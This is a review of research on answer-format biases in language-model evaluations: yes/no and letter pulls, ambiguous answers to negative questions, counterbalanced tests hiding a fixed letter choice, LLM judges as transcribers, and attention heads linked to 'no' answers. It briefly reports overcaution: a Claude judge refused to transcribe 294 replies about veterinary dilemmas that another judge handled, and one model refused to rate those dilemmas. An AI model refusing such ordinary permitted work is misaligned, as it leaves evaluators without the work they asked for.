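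Each score combines 24 versions of the rating question, with different wordings, scales and directions. The versions gave fairly similar results. Within a configuration, scores typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, while scores for different dilemmas covered a range of at least 1.35. Scores can also differ sharply between models. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99, while leading models averaged −0.67. An evaluator can't prove what a model values from its ratings, but can check whether the model's yes/no answers fit them.

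### A bias in words and a bias in letters

The table gives results for eight models with reasoning switched off. The first three columns come from yes/no answers and the last two from answers with the letters A and B. The combined pull is what an ordinary approve/oppose test measures when "yes" comes first. Negative values mean a pull towards "no", the last option, denying or the letter B, depending on the column.

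| Model | Combined pull | Word pull | Position pull | Verdict attachment | Label pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.07 |
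| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5's combined pull of −0.91 means that it said yes to only about 5% of the approval and opposition questions, taken together, when "yes" came first. It said yes to about 26% when "no" came first. Its ratings ranged from −0.95 to +0.67, so it did distinguish between the dilemmas, but its yes/no answers reflected almost none of these differences.

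GPT-5.6-Luna said yes to about 46% of the same questions, so a developer who ran only the usual flip test would conclude, correctly for yes/no questions, that Luna is nearly unbiased and Sonnet 4.5 is badly biased. But when the answers are letters, Luna affirms what the question proposes about 71% of the time, averaged over all label mappings and orders, compared with 52% for Sonnet 4.5. The flip test misses Luna's tendency to affirm because a bias towards the word "no" can cancel it out.

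Sonnet 4.5 is also biased when the labels are letters, strongly favouring B. If A always meant yes, it would answer yes only about 32% of the time. Its verdict attachment is uncertain because only 11 of the 18 dilemmas had a complete set of usable answers. The 95% interval runs from −0.07 to +0.17, and the estimate is −0.13 when the labels are the digits 1 and 2.

Luna's result is more robust. Huang repeated the test with five pairs of labels, including digits and Chinese words for yes and no, at three reasoning settings. All 15 estimates for Luna fell between +0.16 and +0.42. GPT-5.4 mini's estimates were also positive with all five pairs. Sonnet 5's were less consistent, with +0.25 for digits but −0.10 for plus and minus signs.

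Label pull can be just as specific. Without reasoning, Opus 5 favoured B over A by 0.32 but showed almost no preference between 1 and 2. Real words tend to have a stronger pull than arbitrary symbols, but which words do depends on the model. In July, Sonnet 4.6 had about as strong a pull towards the Chinese word for "no" as towards the English one, while the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a large pull towards the German "nein" and hardly any towards "no".

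The July tests covered five models: Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 with light reasoning, and two Gemini models. In November, all five again had verdict attachments within 0.06 of zero when they answered with A and B. The mistake in July was to generalise from these five. Across all 23 configurations, ten had an interval that excludes zero, and nine of those ten leaned towards affirming. These results don't support the idea that models generally tend to reject.

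The November version reports 276 estimates of bias, of which 139 have intervals that exclude zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias. These biases clearly exist, but the smaller individual estimates are doubtful.

### Rewording the whole question

Huang retested three configurations, including Luna, replacing the approve/oppose pair with two complete questions about opposite actions. A yes to one meant taking the action that sacrifices something for a greater good, and a yes to the other meant following the moral rule against it.

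Under the new wording, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.39 to +0.13 with plus and minus signs, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with digits. All three drops were statistically clear, but the intervals for the new values include zero, so Luna may still have a weak tendency to affirm, or none.

Random variation doesn't explain the drops. Huang also asked Luna hundreds of the same questions again days or weeks later. Only 85.6% of the individual answers matched, but the average moved by just 0.001 because the differences almost cancelled out.

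Luna's word pull changed too, from −0.03 to −0.29. The two changes are consistent if its tendency to affirm is equally strong in words and letters. The word "no" would then account for −0.03 − 0.42 = −0.45 with the original pair and −0.29 − 0.13 = −0.42 with the new one. Luna would have a fairly steady preference for the word "no" and a tendency to affirm that depends on the question. With "approve" and "oppose", these nearly cancel, so the flip test detects neither. This calculation uses Huang's published values, but he didn't do it himself or test the assumption behind it.

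The tendency to answer yes may depend on the question. A respondent might approve of a sacrifice in some ways and oppose it in others, and so answer yes both when asked if they approve and when asked if they oppose it. It is harder to answer yes to two questions about incompatible actions.

Given the supplement, the +0.42 in Huang's abstract applies only to the approve/oppose design. Evaluators who use that design with letters should still expect the bias, but the +0.42 doesn't measure how readily Luna agrees in general or establish that Luna is more biased than Sonnet 4.5 whenever the two models answer with letters.

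Complete questions don't always remove bias either. With them, Haiku's combined pull grew from −0.74 to −0.94 and Sonnet 4.5's from −0.91 to −0.96, so both models said no to almost everything. In July, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 had a pull of −0.32 with approve/oppose pairs but −0.12 with the original closing questions from Cheung and colleagues.

### What reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the pull towards "no" in several Claude models but had different effects on the GPT models. The table compares each model without reasoning and at the highest reasoning setting Huang tested for it.

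| Model | Word pull | Position pull | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.15 | +0.04 → −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
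| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 | +0.42 → +0.23 |

Reasoning removed nearly all of Opus 5's bias. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the position pull but barely changed the word pull. GPT-5.4 mini gained a pull towards the word "yes", which was stronger at low reasoning effort (+0.18) than at high effort (+0.10). Luna's verdict attachment fell by about half at the highest setting.

Reasoning can also change a model's stance. When reasoning was raised from none to high effort, the average ratings of Luna and GPT-5.4 mini moved by about 0.19 towards accepting the sacrifice. An evaluator who turns on reasoning to reduce a format bias may therefore measure a different opinion.

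The reasoning-effort setting is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1%. Even at high effort, Luna skipped reasoning on 62% of the main yes/no questions. Comparing "off" with "low" therefore often means comparing two sets of answers produced without reasoning.

When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 reasoning tokens, it typically used seven. Yet its position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.06, and it stopped refusing to rate the veterinary dilemmas. Seven tokens are hardly enough for a moral argument, so enabling reasoning probably changed something besides the amount of reasoning.

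Results for the same model name can also change with the test date. Huang compared answers from Sonnet 4.6 in June and August, with reasoning off both times. One measure of its preference for a position shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while its combined pull towards "no" stayed at −0.273. The comparison is small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Anthropic's documentation describes the model's weights as fixed but allows for changes in the software that serves it. Huang also tested the maximum reasoning setting about two weeks after the other Sonnet 4.6 settings, so some of the improvement shown for reasoning in the table may come from the later date.

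### How firm opinions hide a bias

Because firm views leave little room for a bias to show, the average pull depends on which dilemmas are in the test. Huang therefore fitted a curve that relates each yes/no answer to the model's rating of the same dilemma. With θ for the rating score, and p₊ and p₋ again for the two endorsement rates of a flip pair, the model of the answers is

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

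p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The offset m measures how far the answer format shifts the point at which the model goes from rejecting to endorsing. It is negative for a pull towards "no". The width s measures how gradually the model makes that switch, so a small s means that even a slight preference produces a nearly certain answer.

Take an invented model with m = −0.2 and s = 0.15. The table shows its answers to four dilemmas.

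| Rating score θ | p₊ ("yes" endorses) | p₋ ("no" endorses) | Pull, p₊ − p₋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21% | 79% | −0.58 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 97% | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 94% | 99.5% | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | 99.1% | 99.9% | −0.01 |

The same model, with the same susceptibility, would show almost no bias on a test made up of cases like the last one and a huge bias on a test made up of cases like the first.

Gemini 3 Flash may be a real example. Its average word pull is only −0.06, but 30 of its 36 endorsement rates (two for each dilemma) were at or close to 0% or 100%. At an exact tie, the equations give a pull of 2σ(m/s) − 1. For Gemini's fitted values this is about −0.53, with an interval from roughly zero to −0.63, so these dilemmas can't show whether the model is unbiased or very susceptible. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning also has an average word pull close to zero, but only eight of its 36 rates were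 at an extreme. Its estimated pull at a tie is −0.05, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.11, which is better evidence that its bias is small.

The fit also suggests that reasoning made Haiku more decisive, which protects most of its answers from the bias, but no less biased when it is truly undecided. With reasoning, the offset for the word "no" shrank from −0.42 to −0.17, but the width also shrank, from 0.38 to 0.14. The pull at an exact tie was therefore about as strong with reasoning (−0.54) as without it (−0.50). On a dilemma with a score of 0.6, reasoning weakened the pull from −0.32 to −0.04. Huang flags the fit with reasoning as less reliable because many of the answers were at an extreme.

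The width s is easily confused with sampling temperature because both affect how random the answers look. Huang separated them in two open models whose token probabilities he could read. The temperature he recovered from sampled answers was about 1, as it should have been. The width s was between 0.27 and 0.30, and it fell by roughly half when the models used reasoning.

To test the fit, Huang used the values for Haiku without reasoning to predict its answers to ten new dilemmas. He recorded the predictions before looking at any of the new yes/no answers.

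| | Earlier average | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pull | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position pull | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The fit predicted word pull better than reusing the earlier average did, but it predicted position pull worse. It was also poor at predicting which dilemmas would show the most bias, with correlations of 0.20 for word pull and 0.39 for position pull. The fit is useful as a warning that a small average may come from firm opinions, but it gives much less support for treating m and s as fixed traits that carry over to any set of questions.

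### When 50% means the model ignored the options

A test can also fail when answers average out to an even split. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 40 times whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake or raise it privately, with reporting as option A in half the prompts and option B in the other half. Three models might answer as follows.

| Model | Chooses reporting when it is A | Chooses reporting when it is B | Overall |
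|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Always answers A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |
| Prefers reporting | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 80% |

The first two models both score 50% overall, although the second may have a strong opinion that its answers never show. Swapping the options ensures that neither letter gives reporting an advantage, but that score doesn't mean a model is indifferent.

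Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this problem in models that people use. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about competing values in Korean and collected 40 answers per dilemma from each model. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times under each arrangement, so each option received exactly 50% of its answers. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped, and chose the same option 93% of the time.

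Won and colleagues summarise each model with an index of how strongly it commits to one side:

Index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |share choosing the first side − 0.5|

The index is 0 if every dilemma splits evenly and 1 if the model always chooses the same side in each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48, which would make them the three least opinionated models. They were also the three that most often gave the same majority letter under both arrangements, which Won and colleagues call position lock. DeepSeek did so on all 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11 and Sonnet on 9.

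Across the nine models, the index and the share of locked dilemmas had a correlation of −0.986. This mostly follows from how the index is calculated, because a fully locked dilemma adds nothing to it.

Some apparent locks will occur by chance. A model that answered by coin flip would have the same majority letter under both arrangements about 34% of the time, or on about six of the 18 dilemmas. (The figure is below 50% because ties don't count as locks.) DeepSeek and Opus are clearly above this level. Sonnet's nine locks could be due to chance, and Won and colleagues leave that question open.

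Another reason to be suspicious of DeepSeek's score of 0.06 is that it is too close to an even split to be due to chance. Forty coin flips rarely give exactly 20 heads, so a model that chose at random would score about 0.13 on the index.

The lock also depended on how the researchers accessed the model and whether reasoning was on. In Opus, the share of locked dilemmas was 61% through command-line clients, 39% through the developer's API, and 22% with reasoning enabled. The index was 0.34, 0.66 and 0.64 in the same three conditions. Reasoning was off in the first two, so it can't explain the rise from 0.34 to 0.66. DeepSeek had no usable middle condition, but with reasoning its locked share fell from 100% to 22% and its index rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

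The client may be responsible. Huang intercepted the requests that such programs send and found that, by default, Claude's command-line client adds a system prompt of nearly 18,000 characters about software engineering, along with descriptions of 30 tools. In a control experiment by Won and colleagues, a system prompt of this kind alone changed how a model answered.

Won and colleagues argue only that the earlier scores didn't measure values at all. They don't treat the answers given with reasoning as the model's true values. Comparing which side two models take is safer, because a locked model scores near 50% and seldom appears to firmly take the opposite side from another model.

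Evaluators can detect a lock by reporting results for each arrangement separately. In Huang's design, a complete lock on one letter would produce a label pull of +1 or −1, with stance and verdict attachment both at zero.

### Probabilities with nothing between yes and no

Kang's question-order audit ran into a related problem, because nearly all the models' answers were close to certain. He borrowed his test from research on people. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him after Al Gore. Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Even so, the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. This pattern holds across 72 sets of human data, and Kang tested whether it also holds for language models.

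He tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by asking two yes-or-no questions in one conversation and keeping the first answer in the text. He then calculated the probability of each pair of answers from the token probabilities. The model passed every check he had specified in advance, and its sampled answers agreed with the calculated probabilities. But its answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 question pairs when it answered directly, and for 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent.

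When a model answers with near certainty, the test shows little about how it combines two judgments. Suppose the model says yes to both questions with 99.9% probability, whichever comes first. The chance of two different answers is then about 0.2% in both orders, and the equality holds only because the model hardly ever gives different answers. If changing the order completely flips one answer, that chance rises from about 0% to about 100% and the equality fails. If the flip happens under only one of two label mappings, the average difference across the mappings is about 50 percentage points.

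Kang therefore recommends swapping the labels and also checking whether the probabilities vary enough before interpreting them. His study is a pilot with one small model, so it can't show how common the problem is, but Huang found something similar in larger models. In his July data, the better-behaved configurations gave the same answer in every repeat for 82% to 92% of the combinations of dilemma and question wording. Still, for 15% to 50% of the dilemmas, two equivalent wordings produced opposite majority answers. A probability close to 100% may therefore mean only that the model answers consistently under one wording.

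## Does the opening yes or no match the rest of the answer?

Most of the tests described so far score only the first word or letter of a reply. This works if the evaluator knows what that word or letter stands for. After "Do you agree?", a "yes" means the respondent agrees. After "Do you not agree?", a respondent who disagrees could reasonably say either "yes" or "no", and an evaluator who reads only that word may record the opposite of what the respondent thinks.

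### Two ways to answer a negative question

Linguists distinguish two systems for answering negative questions. In a polarity system, "yes" goes with a positive sentence and "no" with a negative one. In a truth system, "yes" confirms the negative proposition in the question and "no" rejects it. The table shows the possible answers to "Do you not agree?".

| The respondent | Polarity system | Truth system |
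|---|---|---|
| Agrees | "Yes, I agree" | "No, I agree" |
| Does not agree | "No, I don't agree" | "Yes, I don't agree" |

In *How to answer a negative question*, Holmberg gives the example "Are you not tired?". A Japanese speaker who isn't tired answers "un" (yes), while a Swedish speaker who isn't tired answers "nej" (no). He lists 30 languages that reportedly use the truth system, including Japanese, Korean and Mandarin, and 25 that use the polarity system. Some languages on the first list also allow polarity answers.

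English uses both the polarity system and the truth system. "Yes" to "Isn't John coming?" means that he is coming. But when the question is "Is John not coming?", some speakers take "yes" to mean that he isn't, and others find it unclear. "Yes" to "Does John sometimes not show up on time?" can only mean that he is sometimes late. Holmberg's simplified rule is that answers follow the polarity system when the question has "n't" and the truth system when it has a separate "not".

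Goodhue and Wagner, in *Intonation, yes and no*, make a similar distinction between "Isn't Jane coming?", where "yes" has one meaning, and "Is Jane not coming?", where "yes" and "no" can each mean either that she is coming or that she isn't. In their experiments, speakers who contradicted a negative question often used a distinctive intonation, which affected how listeners understood a bare "yes" or "no". A language model's written reply has no intonation to clarify its meaning. Braun's "Don't you agree" uses the contracted "n't", so it is probably less ambiguous than he feared, at least for speakers of American English.

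German and French each have a third answer word for rejecting a negative, "doch" in German and "si" in French. A German speaker who answers "doch" to "Do you not agree?" clearly agrees. A "ja" or "nein" from someone who doesn't agree is still ambiguous, because both words can confirm a negative. Claus, Meijer and colleagues (2017) tested this with negative statements in *Puzzling response particles*. Most German speakers found "ja" more acceptable, but some preferred "nein".

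### One reply, read twice

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* measures how often the opening word misleads an evaluator. The researchers collected about 1.1 million replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The models judged up to 105 short stories (45 in Korean and French) about acts that ranged from acceptable to clearly wrong. For each story, the researchers asked plain and negative questions using opposite terms, such as whether the act was wrong and whether it was right.

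In one condition, the model had to begin its sentence with yes or no, and the researchers scored each reply twice. First, a fixed rule applied the polarity system to the opening word, so "yes" to "Do you not agree?" counted as agreement. Then another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the whole sentence and recorded which side it took. Both scores come from the same text, so differences between them can't be due to the tested model changing its answer between attempts.

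The scores conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones, averaged over the 48 combinations of model and language. Some of these conflicts were errors by Sonnet 5. When three judges with more reasoning reread a sample, they agreed with its reading of the sentence in 93% to 96% of the conflicts after negative questions, but in only about half of those after plain questions. The opening word therefore probably misleads in about 2% of replies to plain questions and 30% of replies to negative ones.

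To measure the effect on a model's overall results, the researchers scored each story by the share of replies that took a particular side, averaged over the opposite terms. They then correlated the scores from opening words with the scores from whole sentences across stories. The median correlation was 0.99 for plain questions but only 0.67 for negative ones. In a tenth of the combinations for negative questions, the correlation was −0.10 or lower, so the opening words gave almost no useful information about how the model ranked the stories.

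Requiring a yes or no at the start had little effect on how the models ranked the stories, as long as the evaluator read the rest of the sentence. Scores from these sentences had a median correlation of 0.94 with scores from replies in which the models could answer negative questions with any sentence.

Most of the stories also have published ratings from English speakers of how wrong each act is. The models' free sentences had a mean rank correlation of 0.63 with these ratings for both plain and negative questions. For opening words, the correlation fell from 0.60 on plain questions to 0.25 on negative ones.

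Asking about opposite terms cancels a preference for "yes" or "no", but it doesn't correct this error. Suppose a model supports an act and always uses the truth system. It answers "no" to "Do you not support it?" and "yes" to "Do you not oppose it?". The polarity rule counts both answers as opposition. The flip pair then appears to show firm opposition with no preference for either word, although the model supports the act.

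### Which system do models use?

The researchers compared the opening word of each reply with the rest of the sentence to see which system the model had used. The table shows the share of replies that followed the polarity system, averaged over the eight models. The column headings are English examples of each type of question.

| Language | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not oppose it?" |
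|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| French | 97% | 91% | 78% |
| German | 97% | 58% | 59% |
| Chinese | 96% | 21% | 47% |
| Japanese | 80% | No matching question | 42% |
| Korean | 77% | 41% | 42% |

The English results fit Holmberg's rule, since models switched from the polarity system to the truth system when "n't" became "not". The verbs changed too, so the contraction may not be the only cause. Language alone doesn't reliably predict which system the models follow. For questions like "Do you not oppose it?", they followed the truth system more often in English than in Japanese, and for "Don't you think…?", they almost always followed the polarity system in Chinese.

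Individual models also differ widely from these averages. For the English questions in the last column, the polarity share ranged from 1% to 50% across models. When asked "Do you not oppose?" in Japanese, Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B mostly used the polarity system, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral Medium 3.5 mostly used the truth system. An evaluator therefore can't correct the scores by choosing one rule for each language.

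Shares close to 50% are harder to interpret because they may reflect a preference for the word "no" instead of a mixture of two conventions. A model that always begins with "no" would match the polarity system whenever the rest of its answer is negative and the truth system whenever it is positive. Over a balanced set of questions, it would match each system about half the time.

A model is not wrong to use either system. Human speakers also vary, and the researchers did not ask people the same questions.

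### The lean towards "no" remains

Reading the full sentence corrects a misread answer word, but it doesn't remove the lean towards "no" on plain questions. The lean averaged −0.11 on the study's half-difference scale (−0.22 on the flip-pair scale), ranging from −0.05 for GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol to −0.19 for Qwen.

Only 3.3% of the replies to plain questions opened with a yes or no that conflicted with the sentence after it. Scoring the sentences instead of the opening words could therefore change the average of −0.11 by only about 0.03. The models must sometimes have written both that an act was not wrong and that it was not right. They may have been neutral, or may have made the sentence fit a "no" they had already written. Evaluators still need to ask about both "right" and "wrong".

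With negative questions, even the direction of the measured lean is unreliable. When the researchers applied the polarity rule to these questions, the lean changed sign in 19 of the 48 combinations. This probably reflects how the models use "yes" and "no" more than a change in which word they prefer.

Having models answer with letters that stand for full statements avoids the ambiguity. Story scores from these letters had a median correlation of 0.95 between plain and negative questions. The letters also introduce biases, but smaller ones. On plain questions, the models leaned towards the second statement by an average of 0.05 and towards the statement that repeated the question's term by 0.08, on the same half-difference scale. The bias towards the repeated term almost disappeared on negative questions.

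### Errors in the scoring rule

A scoring rule can also misclassify replies to plain questions. In another condition of the six-language study, models had to start with a verdict word such as "wrong" or "oppose". The original rule scored the Japanese "hantai shimasen" ("I do not oppose") as opposition because it matched the word "hantai" but not the negation after it. After the researchers added negation and other word forms to the rule, its rate of conflict with the judged sentences for plain questions in Japanese fell from 12.5% to 1.2%.

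Formatting causes similar losses. Huang asked Haiku 4.5 to answer with a plus or minus sign, but with a strict rule he could read only 12% of its answers in one set because the model had added formatting characters. A more tolerant rule raised this to 97.5%. Ignoring capitalization also recovered about 1,800 answers, nearly all of them French or German words for yes and no. An evaluator who counted these replies as missing or wrong would have mistaken the model's formatting for its judgment.

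Such errors can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional scoring method counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The alternative was an LLM judge that received the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

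With the rule, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Rankings of the four open models tested both ways also became more consistent, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

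Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more a fault of evaluation than of models. Their multiple-choice results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The rule scored the options' probabilities, while the judge scored a written reply, so the comparison changed both how the model answered and how the evaluators read the answer. Rankings also remained unstable on GPQA, a harder question set, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

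Some of the sensitivity was real. When human annotators checked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, they found that for 27% of the questions, a model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%. Such changes can cancel out in the average.

A judge isn't always necessary. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the scoring rule gave rankings as stable as the judge's because it could recognise equivalent ways of writing a correct answer.

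### Letting models answer in their own words

Evaluators can avoid prescribed answer words by letting a model state its decision in its own words and having a second model transcribe it. Huang, who also co-wrote the six-language study, tried this with his moral dilemmas. The model read about two courses of action and wrote what it would do. The transcriber recorded which course the model had chosen, or that it had made no clear commitment.

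Models rarely used this freedom to avoid choosing. Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 of his 23 configurations and had two judges, a Claude Opus model and a GPT model, transcribe them. The judges recorded the same choice for 97.5% of the replies.

The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored and never recorded opposite choices. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a choice, and 77 of them came from one dilemma. Reversing the order of the judges' options, or replacing their labels with neutral ones, never changed a choice to its opposite.

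Huang also correlated the transcribed choices with the graded ratings across dilemmas for each configuration. The median correlation was 0.87, with a range from 0.77 to 0.94. This is good evidence that free text preserves a model's ranking of the dilemmas, but correlation doesn't show how much a format compresses the differences between them. Even for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, which answered "no" to nearly everything when "yes" came first, the stance calculated from balanced yes/no questions correlated with the ratings at 0.81.

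### What free text loses

Free answers tend to lose information about how close a decision was. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, 81% of the story scores from free sentences were at an extreme, meaning that every decisive reply took the same side, compared with 49% of the scores from letters. Part of this gap came from averaging the letter scores over more orders and repeated answers. With one order and one answer per prompt, 57% of the letter scores were at an extreme.

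Letter scores are more graded than free-sentence scores, but they may not contain more information about the model's judgment, because intermediate scores also arise when a model contradicts itself. Changing the term in the question shifted the letter score by at least half the scale in 27% of comparisons, but shifted the free-sentence score by that much in only 8%.

Still, letters seem to preserve something specific to each model. The researchers subtracted the average score for each story in each language, then matched each combination of model and language to the most similar profile among the other 47. With letters, the closest match was the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with 15 for free sentences and about five expected by chance. The lost gradation may explain this difference, but the study doesn't establish that. Balanced letters or ratings may therefore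 be more useful than free text for comparing models in detail.

Judging whether a reply takes a side also introduces errors. In the six-language study, 85% of the free sentences took a clear side, compared with 99% of the letter answers. The researchers left undecided replies out of the scores, which can make a model that often gives such replies look more decisive than it is.

Native readers checked 400 of the judge's transcriptions in Chinese, English, German and Japanese and agreed with 95.5%. In all 18 disagreements, the judge had recorded a reply as taking both sides or depending on conditions, while the reader typically thought the model had taken a side and added a reservation. The readers never found that a reply had made the opposite choice to the one recorded.

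Huang labelled a deliberately difficult sample of 120 replies from his own study without seeing the judges' answers. He agreed with the Claude judge on 88% of the replies it had scored and with the GPT judge on 78%. When he unknowingly labelled 25 of them again, he matched his own earlier answer 88% of the time. Some replies are therefore ambiguous even to a careful human reader, so it makes sense to keep "no clear commitment" as a category rather than force a choice.

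An LLM judge used as a transcriber can also refuse to process replies. The Claude judge refused 294 replies about the two veterinary dilemmas, although the GPT judge scored all of them.

Both transcription studies used moral stories, so it is uncertain how well the method works for factual questions or political surveys. No human checked the Korean and French transcriptions. Identifying which side a reply takes is easier than judging how good it is, so evaluators shouldn't expect 99.3% agreement from judges that assess quality.

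## What inside the model produces the lean?

The tests so far compare a model's answers. With an open model, researchers can also examine or alter the numbers the model computes before it answers. They have found parts of models where a change alters how often the model answers yes. This doesn't explain why training produced the lean, and there is much less evidence on that question.

### Heads that attend to "No"

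Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one. A head gives each token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the head's output. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if the instruction says to answer Yes or No, a model whose heads give more weight to "No" than to "Yes" will tend to write "No".

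They therefore gave each head a negative attention score. If a_Yes and a_No are the weights a head puts on the two words in the instruction, then

score = Σ (a_No + a_Yes) × log(a_No / a_Yes)

where the sum runs over the tokens that follow the instruction. At one token, a head with weights of 0.30 on "No" and 0.10 on "Yes" contributes 0.4 × ln 3, or about 0.44. A head with weights of 0.03 and 0.01 has the same preference for "No" but contributes only 0.04, because it mostly attends to other words.

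In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the total score of all heads correlated with the model's confidence in "no" at 0.36 to 0.63. Yu and colleagues then listed the 100 heads with the most consistently high scores, separately for general knowledge, mathematics and logic questions. The lists shared 74% to 80% of their heads. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists would share about 10%.

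Yu and colleagues conclude that these heads attend to "No" regardless of the question. But their prompt prints "No" after "Yes" and just before the question, so a head that attends to the most recent option would also score highly. The score is also a poor way to compare models. On reworded school mathematics problems, Gemma scored higher than Mistral (160 versus 116), although the published precision and recall imply that Gemma answered yes to at least three quarters of the questions and Mistral to about 16%.

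To reduce the lean, the researchers retrained up to 30 of the selected heads, one at a time. They used questions that the model had wrongly answered "No" despite knowing the answer, so the correct answer was always "Yes". The table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct, and recall is the hit rate.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
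| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge | 87.1% → 87.7% | 91.9% → 86.4% | 79.5% → 87.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 53.7% → 54.5% | 58.7% → 53.1% | 33.6% → 83.8% |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 50.1% → 51.2% | 51.8% → 50.9% | 16.3% → 78.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, logic | 49.2% → 49.6% | 52.9% → 52.8% | 11.0% → 18.2% |

Retraining balanced Llama's wrong yes and wrong no answers on general knowledge, but on mathematics it replaced a lean towards no with a lean towards yes. Llama's share of yes answers in mathematics rose from about 29% to about 80%, when roughly half the correct answers were yes, and its accuracy hardly changed. Yu and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It rose from 0.43 to 0.65, but a model that always answered yes would have scored about 0.67.

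Training almost any part of a model on examples whose answer is always "Yes" might make it say yes more often. Retraining randomly chosen heads worked less well than retraining the selected ones, which suggests that the selected heads are a good place to intervene. But some variants of the method improved F1 while the attention score rose, so the score and the lean can change independently.

A year later, Song and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, studied behaviour and found that the lean towards "no" was strongest when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. This is compatible with attention heads that always favour "No", because a constant bias changes the answer mainly when the evidence for either answer is weak.

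### A direction shared by different formats

Studying the heads that attend to the words "Yes" and "No" can't show whether the model has also formed a judgment independent of those words. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for one by asking for the same judgments in two formats. Qwen2.5-14B judged 175 value statements, either by choosing A (support) or B (oppose) or by giving a rating from 0 to 9. For each format and layer, the researchers found the direction along which the model's internal activity varied most.

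The directions for the two formats were most alike in layer 28 of 48, with a correlation of 0.76. The model's position along the direction in that layer also predicted its choice between A and B, with a correlation of 0.89. Across eight models, the researchers selected layers between 42% and 74% of the way through the network. This suggests that models form a judgment in much the same way for both formats in the middle layers, then turn it into a letter or a digit in later ones.

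The researchers also steered the model by adding multiples of this direction to its activity. Steering changed the model's ratings as well as its choices, and it changed how positively the model judged news headlines when the labels were M and N. A preference for the letter A therefore can't explain the effect.

However, the direction doesn't separate a favourable judgment from a preference for favourable words. When the model had to pick one of two words in a neutral prompt, steering shifted its choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no clear effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana". If "yes" and "no" behave like "correct" and "incorrect", a single change inside the model could make its judgments more favourable and "yes" answers more likely.

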